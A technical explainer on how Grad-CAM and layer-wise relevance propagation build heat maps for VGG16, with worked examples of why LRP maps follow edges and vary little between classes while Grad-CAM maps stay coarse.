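# Edge emphasis and loss of resolution in layer-wise relevance propagation, CLRP and SGLRP, compared with Grad-CAM

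## How Grad-CAM and relevance propagation turn a class score into a heat map

A heat map is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each place in a picture contributed to a neural network's output for one class. Researchers usually lay it over the picture in colour, so that a reader can check whether a network that classified a photograph as "zebra" relied on the animal or on the grass behind it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides the class score among all the pixels of the image. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), builds a small map from one layer deep inside the network and stretches it over the picture.

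A Grad-CAM map changes with the class being explained, but it is blurry. An LRP map has a value for every pixel and looks sharp, but its high values tend to fall on edges in the image, often the same edges regardless of the class. Both weaknesses come from the arithmetic used to compute the maps, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The network: VGG16

Most comparisons of the two methods use VGG16, an image classifier that Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Gibaru and Nyiri still used it as a main test network in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (November 2026). VGG16 takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. It outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.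 Its 16 layers contain about 138 million adjustable numbers, mostly weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the right category usually gets the highest output.

Thirteen of the 16 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and in VGG16 each filter covers a window of 3 × 3 positions. At each step the layer multiplies the values in the window by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results for one filter form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern the filter matches. Filters in the early layers match edges and textures, and those in the late layers match patterns closer to parts of objects. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

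Five max-pooling layers shrink the grids. Each keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 window, so the side of the grid halves from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. The last convolutional layer comes just before the fifth pooling layer and outputs 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions. Stacking convolutional layers widens the area each position depends on. Two stacked 3 × 3 filters cover 5 × 5 positions, and three cover 7 × 7. With the pooling layers in between, each position in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on a window 196 pixels across, most of the width of the image.

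Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. They have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The last thousand numbers are the class scores, also called logits. A final function, softmax, turns the scores $y^1, y^2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_n e^{y^n}}$$

A class can lose softmax probability merely because another class's score rose, since all classes share the same denominator. Standard Grad-CAM and LRP start from the score $y^c$ before softmax, which does not depend on the other classes' scores.

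### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues chose to read the map off the last convolutional layer because its features are the most meaningful ones that still have a location. The fully connected layers after it lose track of where things were. What remains is to decide which of the 512 feature maps matter for the class in question, and for that they use the gradient. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score for class $c$ would rise if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over all $Z$ positions of the map to get a single weight:

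$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and applies a ReLU to the total:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose that the last convolutional layer had only two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions, and that the picture showed a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom left:

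$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Say the gradients of the "cat" score with respect to the four values of $A^1$ are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. Let the gradients for $A^2$ average −0.2. The weighted sum and the ReLU then give

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.8 \\ -1.0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

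For "dog" the feature maps stay as they are and only the weights change. With −0.1 and 0.4 the result is

$$-0.1\,A^1 + 0.4\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0.2 \\ 2.0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ 2.0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The peak has moved from the top left to the bottom left, largely because negative weights let evidence for the dog count against the cat at the same position. However, averaging discards the spatial variation in the gradients. The four gradients for $A^1$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and the method replaced them all with 0.5. Each feature map gets one weight for the whole image, so all spatial variation in the result comes from the feature maps.

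Selvaraju and colleagues chose to end the formula with a ReLU to keep only the locations that support the class, because they reasoned that negative values probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, they report, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. Later methods have used the formula as a template. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on methods of this type and found that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result.

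### Why the stretched map cannot trace an outline

On VGG16 the formula yields a map of 14 × 14 cells. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels so that it can be laid over the photograph, filling each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. The 50,176 pixel values are therefore all computed from 196 numbers, one for each block of 16 × 16 pixels.

The enlarged map cannot reproduce a sharp outline. At the edge of a cat's ear, the image changes from cat to sofa within a pixel or two, but the centres of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, and interpolation between them produces only a gradual slope. The map also cannot show where in a block the edge lies, because each cell has one number for the whole block. Moreover, each cell draws on a window 196 pixels wide, so a high value locates the evidence only loosely.

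A coarse patch of colour over the right animal is enough for many purposes, but it gives little help to a dermatologist who needs to judge the irregular border of a skin lesion, an example from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). Feature maps from an earlier layer, where the grid is still 56 × 56 or larger, offer more detail. But Domeniconi and colleagues observe that these maps are often noisy and less class-discriminative, meaning that they change less, or less appropriately, when one asks about a different class. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen the same decline when they moved from deep to shallow layers in another type of network, the ResNet. Choosing a different layer therefore does not fix the coarseness of ordinary Grad-CAM, because earlier layers add detail but make the map less specific to the class.

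Selvaraju and colleagues also offered a sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which some later studies test instead of the plain version, including *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019). The variant adds guided backpropagation, which carries the gradient of the class score back to the pixels and blocks negative values at every ReLU, in both the forward and backward directions. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the resulting picture shows details such as stripes, eyes and pointed ears, but it is nearly identical whichever animal's class is chosen. Multiplying it pixel by pixel with the enlarged Grad-CAM map suppresses the other animal. The product therefore gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation and nearly all its class information from the coarse Grad-CAM map, so a good score for Guided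 Grad-CAM is weak evidence about plain Grad-CAM.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP goes the whole way from the class score to the pixels. It treats the score as a quantity to share out. The top unit for class $c$ receives the full score $y^c$ as its relevance, passes it to the units that feed it, and those pass it on in turn until it reaches the image. Bach and colleagues required that nothing disappear or arise on the way. If $R^{(l)}_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the image, then

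$$y^c = \dots = \sum_j R^{(l+1)}_j = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_i R^{(1)}_i$$

Under this conservation principle, a pixel with relevance 0.3 accounts for 0.3 points of the score. The principle doesn't determine how the score is distributed among the pixels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that spreading the score evenly over all pixels would satisfy conservation, and so would assigning all of it to the first pixel. Any meaning in an LRP map must therefore come from the propagation rule, the formula that divides a unit's relevance among the units below it.

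Bach and colleagues began with shares in proportion to contributions. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $x_i w_{ij}$, and it receives the fraction $x_i w_{ij} / \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}$ of the relevance of $j$. The trouble lies in the denominator. Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, and then the fractions become enormous. The $z^+$ rule of Montavon and colleagues avoids this by counting positive contributions only:

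$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Inside VGG16 the values $x_i$ are never negative, because they have passed through a ReLU. So every share is between zero and one, and a positive score produces a map without negative values.

A network of three units with no biases illustrates the rule. Two hidden units, P and Q, take two pixels, A and B, as input and feed one output unit. Pixel A has the value 1 and pixel B has the value 2.

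- P has weight 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so its value is 3 + 1 = 4.
- Q has weight −1 for A and 2 for B, so its value is −1 + 4 = 3.
- The output unit has weight 2 for P and 1 for Q, so the score is 8 + 3 = 11.

In the backward pass, P has a relevance of 8 and Q a relevance of 3, because those are the points each contributed to the total of 11. P received 3 from A and 1 from B, so it passes three quarters of its relevance (6 points) to A and one quarter (2 points) to B. Only B contributed positively to Q, so B gets all 3 of Q's points. Pixel A ends with 6 and pixel B with 2 + 3 = 5, which add up to 11, as conservation requires.

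Under the original proportional rule, Q would instead pass −1 to A and 4 to B, which leaves A with 5 and B with 6. The total is again 11, but now B ranks first, because this rule counts the fact that A lowers Q and the $z^+$ rule does not. Neither ranking matches the effect of removing a pixel, since setting either A or B to zero lowers the score from 11 to 6. Gibaru and Nyiri make the general point that relevance propagation shows how the output is shared among the inputs, not how it would respond to a change in them.

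### The pixel layer, pooling and biases

At the bottom of the network the $z^+$ rule runs into a difficulty. VGG16 subtracts the average colour of the training images from every pixel before it does anything else, so a darker-than-average pixel has a negative value, and the shares may turn negative or the denominator may vanish. Montavon and colleagues derived a separate rule for this layer, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, in which $\mathcal{B}$ stands for the box of permitted pixel values. With $l_i$ as the lowest value that input $i$ can take, $h_i$ as the highest, and $w^-_{ij}$ as the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, the rule assigns each connection a contribution $s_{ij}$ and shares out the relevance in proportion to it:

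$$s_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w^+_{ij} + (x_i - h_i)\,w^-_{ij}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} s_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For a positive weight, the contribution $s_{ij}$ reduces to $(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}$, the weight times the distance of the pixel from its darkest possible value. For a negative weight, it reduces to $(h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}|$, which uses the distance from the brightest possible value. Neither expression can be negative. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a pixel at −0.4 contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under a weight of 2, and 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 under a weight of −2. Adding the relevance of the red, green and blue values at each pixel gives a single map.

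Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, describe a typical set-up for VGG16. They apply the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the first convolutional layer and the $z^+$ rule at every later layer with weights. At a max-pooling layer, all the relevance goes to the position that had the largest value in its 2×2 window. Gu and colleagues ignore the biases when propagating relevance backward, whereas Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as one more unit that can receive relevance.

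Gibaru and Nyiri, who also count biases as recipients of relevance, applied the $z^+$ rule to 200 photographs. They found that VGG16 conserved the score up to rounding error, but that on average 16 per cent of it ended on the biases, so the pixels in such a map add up to about 84 per cent of the score. Conservation can fail in newer designs. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, skip connections add a layer's input to its output. When both terms of such a sum are negative, the $z^+$ rule has no positive contribution to follow, and Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median loss of 45 per cent of the score. Since VGG16 does conserve the score, a failure of conservation is unlikely to explain the faults that critics find in its maps.

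### The complaint, and two meanings of resolution

Gu and colleagues made the best-known version of the complaint. They computed LRP maps on VGG16 and two other networks for the three most probable classes and for ten other classes chosen at random, and the maps for one image were almost identical. They also observed that pixels on salient edges always received more relevance than other pixels, whether or not they distinguished the target class from the rest. They judged both by eye, but Gibaru and Nyiri have since measured how similar the maps are. For 50 photographs, they ranked the pixels by their $z^+$ relevance for the most probable class and again for the second most probable, and the correlation between the two rankings was 1.00. This number alone might overstate the problem, because a classifier's top two guesses are often similar things, such as two breeds of dog. That explanation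 is less convincing given that Gu and colleagues also found almost identical maps for randomly chosen classes.

Contrastive LRP (CLRP), by Gu and colleagues, and softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), by Iwana and colleagues, aim to restore the heat map's dependence on class by subtracting relevance for other classes.

Relevance on an edge can be correct. Montavon and colleagues show a photograph of a volcano in which the relevance lies along both sides of the mountain's outline. They consider this correct, since a network needs both sides of an edge to detect it, and the outline is much of what makes a volcano recognisable. The term edge emphasis refers only to a map's tendency to put high values on edges whether or not they matter to the class. One cannot tell by looking at a heat map whether a sharp outline reflects relevance to the class or edge emphasis.

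The nominal resolution of a heat map is the number of pixels in it, while its effective resolution is the smallest region over which its class-specific content can vary. Once enlarged, a Grad-CAM map for VGG16 has a nominal resolution of 224 × 224, but its effective resolution is still about one cell, or 16 × 16 pixels. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) describes explanations at the resolution of the input image as impossible for CAM-based methods. This makes sense only for effective resolution, because any map can be enlarged to the size of the input.

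Relevance propagation can produce the same mismatch. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tried spreading relevance evenly over the inputs of each unit throughout the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG16. The resulting map had a value for every pixel but was still a coarse blob, much like one from class activation mapping. The $z^+$ rule produces crisp lines instead, but effective resolution depends on how the map changes between classes, which the crispness of a single map doesn't show. If the pixels rank in the same order of relevance for two classes, the fine lines carry hardly any information about either class, and a map with 50,176 distinct values may locate the evidence for a class less well than Grad-CAM does with 196.

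## Mathematical analysis: why relevance maps follow edges and depend little on the class

Relevance propagation starts after the network has processed the image and computed the value of every unit. The class being explained affects only the first step of the backward pass, at the top of the network. The rest of the calculation is the same for "zebra" as for "elephant". Splitting the calculation after this first step shows how much the class can change a map and helps explain why the unchanging part looks like a drawing of the image's edges.

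### A map as an average of fixed pictures

Write $K_{ij}$ for the share of unit $j$'s relevance that the $z^+$ rule gives to unit $i$ below it, which is $x_i w^+_{ij}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all inputs of $j$. The activations $x_i$ come from the image and the weights from training, so for a given image the share is a fixed number, whatever the class. One step of the backward pass, $R_i = \sum_j K_{ij} R_j$, multiplies a vector by a matrix. The full pass multiplies by one such matrix per layer, and their product is a single matrix $K$, the propagation kernel:

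$$R^c = K^{(1)} K^{(2)} \cdots K^{(L)}\, r^c = K\, r^c$$

Here $R^c$ is the finished map for class $c$, and $r^c$ holds the relevance of the units in the last hidden layer. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule and max-pooling fit the same scheme. For a max-pooling unit, Gibaru and Nyiri put a 1 at the largest input and a 0 at every other. In VGG16, $r^c$ has 4,096 entries, and $K$ has one column for each entry and one row for each pixel. Many authors also use "kernels" for the small filters of a convolutional layer, which are different.

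The class appears only in $r^c$, which divides the score $y^c$ among the last hidden units in proportion to $x_j w^+_{jc}$, where $w_{jc}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $c$. Apart from the overall factor $y^c$, the maps for two classes can therefore differ only if their positive output weights differ.

Column $j$ of the kernel is the map that one point of relevance on unit $j$ would produce. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that each column's entries are nonnegative and sum to one if biases count as places where relevance can end. The map for any class is therefore the class score times a weighted average of the same 4,096 columns, and only the score and the weights depend on the class.

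The small network of the previous section, with pixels A and B and hidden units P and Q, has the kernel

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network had a second output unit, with weight 1 for P and 3 for Q. The score of this second class would be 4 + 9 = 13, and its map would be 3 for A and 10 for B. Pixel A's share of the total would drop from 55 to 23 per cent. The class matters a good deal here because the two columns are very different. If the columns were (0.55, 0.45) and (0.50, 0.50), A would get between 50 and 55 per cent for any class added to the network.

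In VGG16 the columns seem very similar. For an image that the network classified as a toyshop, Gu and colleagues chose eight active units in the first fully connected layer and propagated relevance from each one separately. The eight maps were almost identical. Columns that start one layer higher, in the last hidden layer, are averages of such maps, so they should be at least as similar to one another.

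### What an edge filter does with relevance

A filter that covers three neighbouring pixels with weights (−1, 0, +1) outputs 1 on the pixels (0, 0, 1), which are dark on the left and bright on the right. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive weights, so the third pixel receives all of this unit's relevance, and the shares are (0, 0, 1). The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, for pixel values from 0 to 1, also assigns relevance to the first pixel, because it has a negative weight and the lowest possible value. Both outer pixels contribute 1, so the shares are (1/2, 0, 1/2).

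On a flat patch, such as (1, 1, 1) or any other uniform brightness, the two weights cancel and the unit's activation $x_i$ is zero. Because $x_i$ is a factor in the unit's share of relevance from the layer above, the unit receives none and passes none on to the pixels.

Sliding the filter along a row of eight pixels with a single edge in the middle shows the result. The filter fires at two positions, centred on pixels 4 and 5. If each of these units holds one point of relevance, the pixels receive:

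| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance, $z^+$ rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The interior of the bright area receives no relevance, even if the bright area is the object that the network recognised. A unit high in the network may well respond to the whole object, but its relevance can reach the pixels only through first-layer units that fired, and with these filters those units lie on the edge.

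The factor $x_i$ is also the reason strong edges receive more relevance than faint ones. It multiplies everything that a hidden unit receives from the layer above and, unlike the relevance of the units in that layer, does not depend on the class. An edge with five times the contrast gives the filter five times the activation, whichever class is being explained.

A silent unit receives no relevance under any rule that divides relevance in proportion to contributions, including the $z^+$ rule and the original one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists two exceptions. The flat rule gives every input of a unit the same share, and the $w^2$ rule uses the shares $w_{ij}^2 / \sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2$. Neither formula contains an activation, so a silent unit can receive relevance. The paper describes their use in the bottom layers of networks that play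 Atari games. Both rules assign relevance to flat areas, but only because they ignore what the units detected there.

Under the ordinary rules, filters with a non-zero response to a uniform patch can also carry relevance to flat interiors. An averaging filter with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) outputs 1 on the patch (1, 1, 1) and passes a third of its relevance to each pixel. Real networks have filters with a similar effect. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) describes the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, as responding partly to edges in brightness and partly to contrasts between colours. A blob-shaped filter that weights red positively and green negatively can respond all over a plain red surface. A positive bias has a similar but weaker effect. If the edge filter above had a bias of 0.1, it would output 0.1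 on a flat patch and could pass on a little relevance. Few surfaces in photographs are really flat anyway, since fur and grass are full of small edges.

Edge filters are nevertheless common enough to dominate. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), trained first-layer filters often detect oriented edges and blobs regardless of the task. Training may not be necessary for maps to follow edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) studied a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions, and found that several explanation methods behaved like edge detectors on it. For the plain gradient, the convolution itself is enough to produce this effect. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of filter weights from those of the nine windows containing the pixel in which the filter fires. In a flat region, all nine windows have the same content, so the filter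 fires in all of them or none, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the filter fires in only some of the windows, so the gradient changes.

### Many filters together: a partial copy of the image

VGG16 has 64 filters in its first layer, and a map combines them all. In two older methods, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, the combined result is crisp and class-insensitive, which was puzzling. Guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM. DeconvNet blocks negative values in the backward pass but ignores which units were inactive in the forward pass. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image regardless of the class.

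The proof treats each image patch and each filter as a vector. A filter fires if its vector is within 90 degrees of the patch's. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired, each multiplied by a positive factor. Because random filters point in all directions, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the sum points roughly along the patch.

Eight filters already do this quite well for a patch of two pixels. If the filters point at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on around the circle, and the patch points at 20°, then the filters at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90° fire. Their sum points at 22.5°, close to the patch, although the filters were not designed to match it. Repeating this for every patch yields a copy of the picture.

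Small filters matter here because they have few values that must match at once. Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat, whereas a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise.

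Unlike random filters, trained filters do not point in all directions, so a patch that none of them responds to disappears from the copy of the image. Patches without edges are the most likely to disappear. To test which layers remove them, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into an otherwise random VGG16, starting from the first layer. Each of the five convolutional stages removed more of the image, while the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer of the trained network, the map became blurry. The sharp lines therefore depend largely on the first layer, while the later convolutional layers remove much of the background.

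This theorem does not cover LRP, but Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended it to the $z^+$ rule, which also discards negative terms. They assumed only that the weights have no preferred direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed a normal distribution. On a VGG16 with random weights, the maps resembled the photograph. On the trained network, they kept a bird's outline but lost the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues then replaced the relevance at an intermediate layer with that layer's activations and propagated these down to the pixels. The resulting pictures still lacked colour and consisted of edges and textures, but they showed the branches. Colour must therefore be lost in the bottom layers and the background in higher ones.

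Their formal results cover a single hidden layer, and extending them to deeper networks requires weights that are perpendicular and equal in length. Zheng and colleagues found that trained VGG16 weights meet these conditions less well than random ones. For trained networks, the evidence for partial image recovery is mainly experimental, and it agrees with the edge-filter calculation.

### ReLU masks and pooling winners

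Gu and colleagues attribute the maps' weak dependence on the class to the ReLU masks and pooling switches from the forward pass. The masks record which units were active, and the switches record which input was largest in each max-pooling window. Only active units can receive relevance in the fully connected layers, and only the selected inputs can receive it at a pooling layer. At the first convolutional layer, relevance can therefore reach only certain units, and only the pixels in those units' windows receive any. When the calculation is repeated for another class, the same units receive relevance, in amounts that Gu and colleagues describe as perhaps slightly different. They conclude that the pattern of the map comes from the masks and switches and has nothing to do with the class. They also rule out the terms neglected in the underlying Taylor expansion as a cause.

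In support, they cite earlier work which found that almost all information about an input image lies in which units are active, and hardly any in their exact values. This is plausible because the on/off pattern has more than enough capacity to encode the image. Gibaru and Nyiri count 13.6 million ReLU units in VGG16, while an image consists of 150,528 eight-bit colour values, or about 1.2 million bits.

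Strong edges receive more relevance for two reasons. The units that respond to them have high activations, so they receive a large share of the relevance from the layer above. Max pooling also favors these units because it passes all the relevance in each window to the unit with the highest activation. This is consistent with the observation by Gu and colleagues that pixels on salient edges always score higher than others.

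But masks and switches determine only where relevance can go, not how much goes to each place, so sharing them is not enough to make maps alike. In the small network, P and Q are both active for either class, so the masks are identical, yet the map changed from (6, 5) to (3, 10). Better evidence comes from the plain gradient, which passes through the same masks and switches as guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found across 10,000 images that it changes far more from class to class than guided backpropagation or DeconvNet does. Gu and colleagues, however, rely on earlier work and count the gradient among the methods that do not discriminate between classes.

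### How the type of pooling affects sharpness

Gu and colleagues compared LRP maps from three networks. AlexNet's maps were blurry, which they attributed to incomplete learning in a network of limited capacity. VGG16 gave sharper maps than GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and they attributed this difference to pooling. VGG16 uses only max-pooling, whereas GoogLeNet also has a few average-pooling layers, which output the mean of each window.

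Max-pooling and average pooling distribute relevance differently in the backward pass. Suppose a 2 × 2 window holds the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, and its output has a relevance of 8. Max-pooling assigns all 8 to the position with the value 3. For average pooling, Gu and colleagues divide the relevance evenly, so each position gets 2, including the one with the value 0. The difference grows with each pooling layer, and VGG16 has four between the image and its last convolutional layer. If we ignore the effect of the filters, four rounds of even division would spread the relevance of one cell over a block of 16 × 16 pixels, while four rounds of max-pooling would assign it to a single pixel.

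Comparing three networks by eye shows the direction of the effect but not its size. GoogLeNet also differs from VGG16 in depth and filter sizes, and Gu and colleagues left it out of their measurements because zero-padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their input, distorted its maps. AlexNet's blur may also come from its first filters, which are 11 × 11 pixels and move in steps of four, whereas VGG16's are 3 × 3 and move in steps of one.

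Nie and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which they changed only the pooling. In a random convolutional network without pooling, DeconvNet produced noise. When they added a max-pooling layer, the cat in the input image became recognisable. DeconvNet ignores the ReLU masks, so in this network the image structure must have come from the positions of the maxima that the pooling layer selected.

### Why repeated sharing makes the columns alike

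Sixt and colleagues, in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), disagree with Gu and colleagues that masks and switches make the maps alike. They attribute the similarity to the shares in the kernel, which are all non-negative. A product of many non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector.

Suppose that each layer has two units and that every layer divides relevance by the same matrix:

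$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556 \\ 0.417 & 0.444 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two classes differ most when one starts with all its relevance on the first unit and the other with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first unit holds 70 per cent of the relevance for one class and 40 per cent for the other. After three layers, it holds 58.3 and 55.6 per cent. Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, so it shrinks from 30 percentage points after the first layer to 9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. Sixt and colleagues describe a similarly exponential decrease for larger matrices.

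In the limit the kernel has the form $K = u\,\gamma^{\top}$, where $u$ is a fixed picture and $\gamma$ a list of factors, one for each unit at the top. The map for class $c$ is then

$$K r^c = (\gamma^{\top} r^c)\, u$$

The bracket is a single number, so changing the class only makes the whole map brighter or darker. Rescaling each map before display, as is usual, removes even that difference.

Sixt and colleagues explain the proof with a cone. The columns of the lowest layer's matrix are arrows with no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Multiplying by each further layer's matrix replaces the arrows with mixtures of them, which stay inside the cone and generally span a narrower one. This connects the two complaints about LRP, because the surviving picture $u$ always lies inside the cone of the lowest layer, where the edge filters are, while the layers above lose their influence on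 its direction.

Negative shares can break the pattern. The original proportional rule permits a matrix such as

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its columns also add up to one, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 4. The rules of Montavon and colleagues conserve relevance and keep it non-negative. These properties turn each layer into an averaging step, which makes the classes converge.

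The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. Non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they have no non-zero position in common. The identity matrix is the simplest excluded limit, since multiplying by it repeatedly mixes nothing and never brings the classes closer. A real network such as VGG16 has a finite number of layers of different sizes, so the theorem indicates a tendency but does not establish how close the classes get.

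### Why class detail survives only at coarse resolution

For finite products there is a standard measure of the gap, half the largest total difference between any two columns:

$$\delta(K) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{j,k} \sum_i |K_{ij} - K_{ik}|$$

$\delta(A)$ is 0 if all columns of $A$ are equal and 1 if some pair of columns has no input in common. For matrices whose columns are non-negative and sum to 1, $\delta(AB) \le \delta(A)\,\delta(B)$, so every layer with $\delta$ below 1 guarantees some convergence.

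Fully connected layers mix well because each unit can draw on the whole layer below. VGG16 has two such steps between the last hidden layer and the convolutional part. Nie and colleagues picked two random units from the first fully connected layer and found that their incoming weights had almost the same distribution. The individual weights still differ, but relevance from the layer above is spread over many of these units, and averaging over them largely cancels the differences. The relevance entering the convolutional layers is therefore likely to be distributed over the grid in much the same way for every class. This fits the rank correlation of 1.00 that Gibaru and Nyiri measured between the maps of the top two classes.

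In a convolutional layer, however, units at opposite corners of the grid have no inputs in common, so $\delta = 1$ and the inequality does not guarantee convergence. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines feature maps at each position without using neighbouring positions. Sixt and colleagues point out that convergence then happens separately at each position.

In this example, there are two positions, left and right, and each has two units that pass relevance through three layers with the matrix $M$. For class $a$, 6 points of relevance start on the first unit at the left and 4 on the second unit at the right. For class $b$, 2 points start on the second unit at the left and 8 on the first unit at the right.

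| | Left, unit 1 | Left, unit 2 | Right, unit 1 | Right, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class $a$, start | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Class $a$, after three layers | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| Class $b$, start | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Class $b$, after three layers | 1.11 | 0.89 | 4.66 | 3.34 |

The totals for left and right survive, 6 against 4 for one class and 2 against 8 for the other. Within each position the division is close to 57 to 43 every time, regardless of the class. For a whole image this suggests the approximation

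$$R^c \approx \sum_p s^c_p\, u_p$$

where $p$ runs over the positions of the last convolutional layer, $s^c_p$ is the relevance that class $c$ has there, and $u_p$ is a fixed pattern of pixels. All the fine lines are in $u_p$. For VGG16 there are 196 positions, so the class can adjust 196 numbers, exactly as many as in a Grad-CAM map.

Because 3 × 3 filters overlap, the patterns $u_p$ of neighbouring cells also overlap in practice. The windows of the last convolutional layer are 196 pixels wide, so all but those of cells at opposite ends of the grid overlap. However, relevance does not spread evenly over the window. If every 3 × 3 filter in VGG16 divided its relevance equally among its nine positions, one cell's relevance would spread around the centre of its window with a standard deviation of about 26 pixels in each direction. Cells a few steps apart would then still have largely separate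 patterns, so class detail could vary over a distance of a few cells, somewhat more coarsely than the 16-pixel grid.

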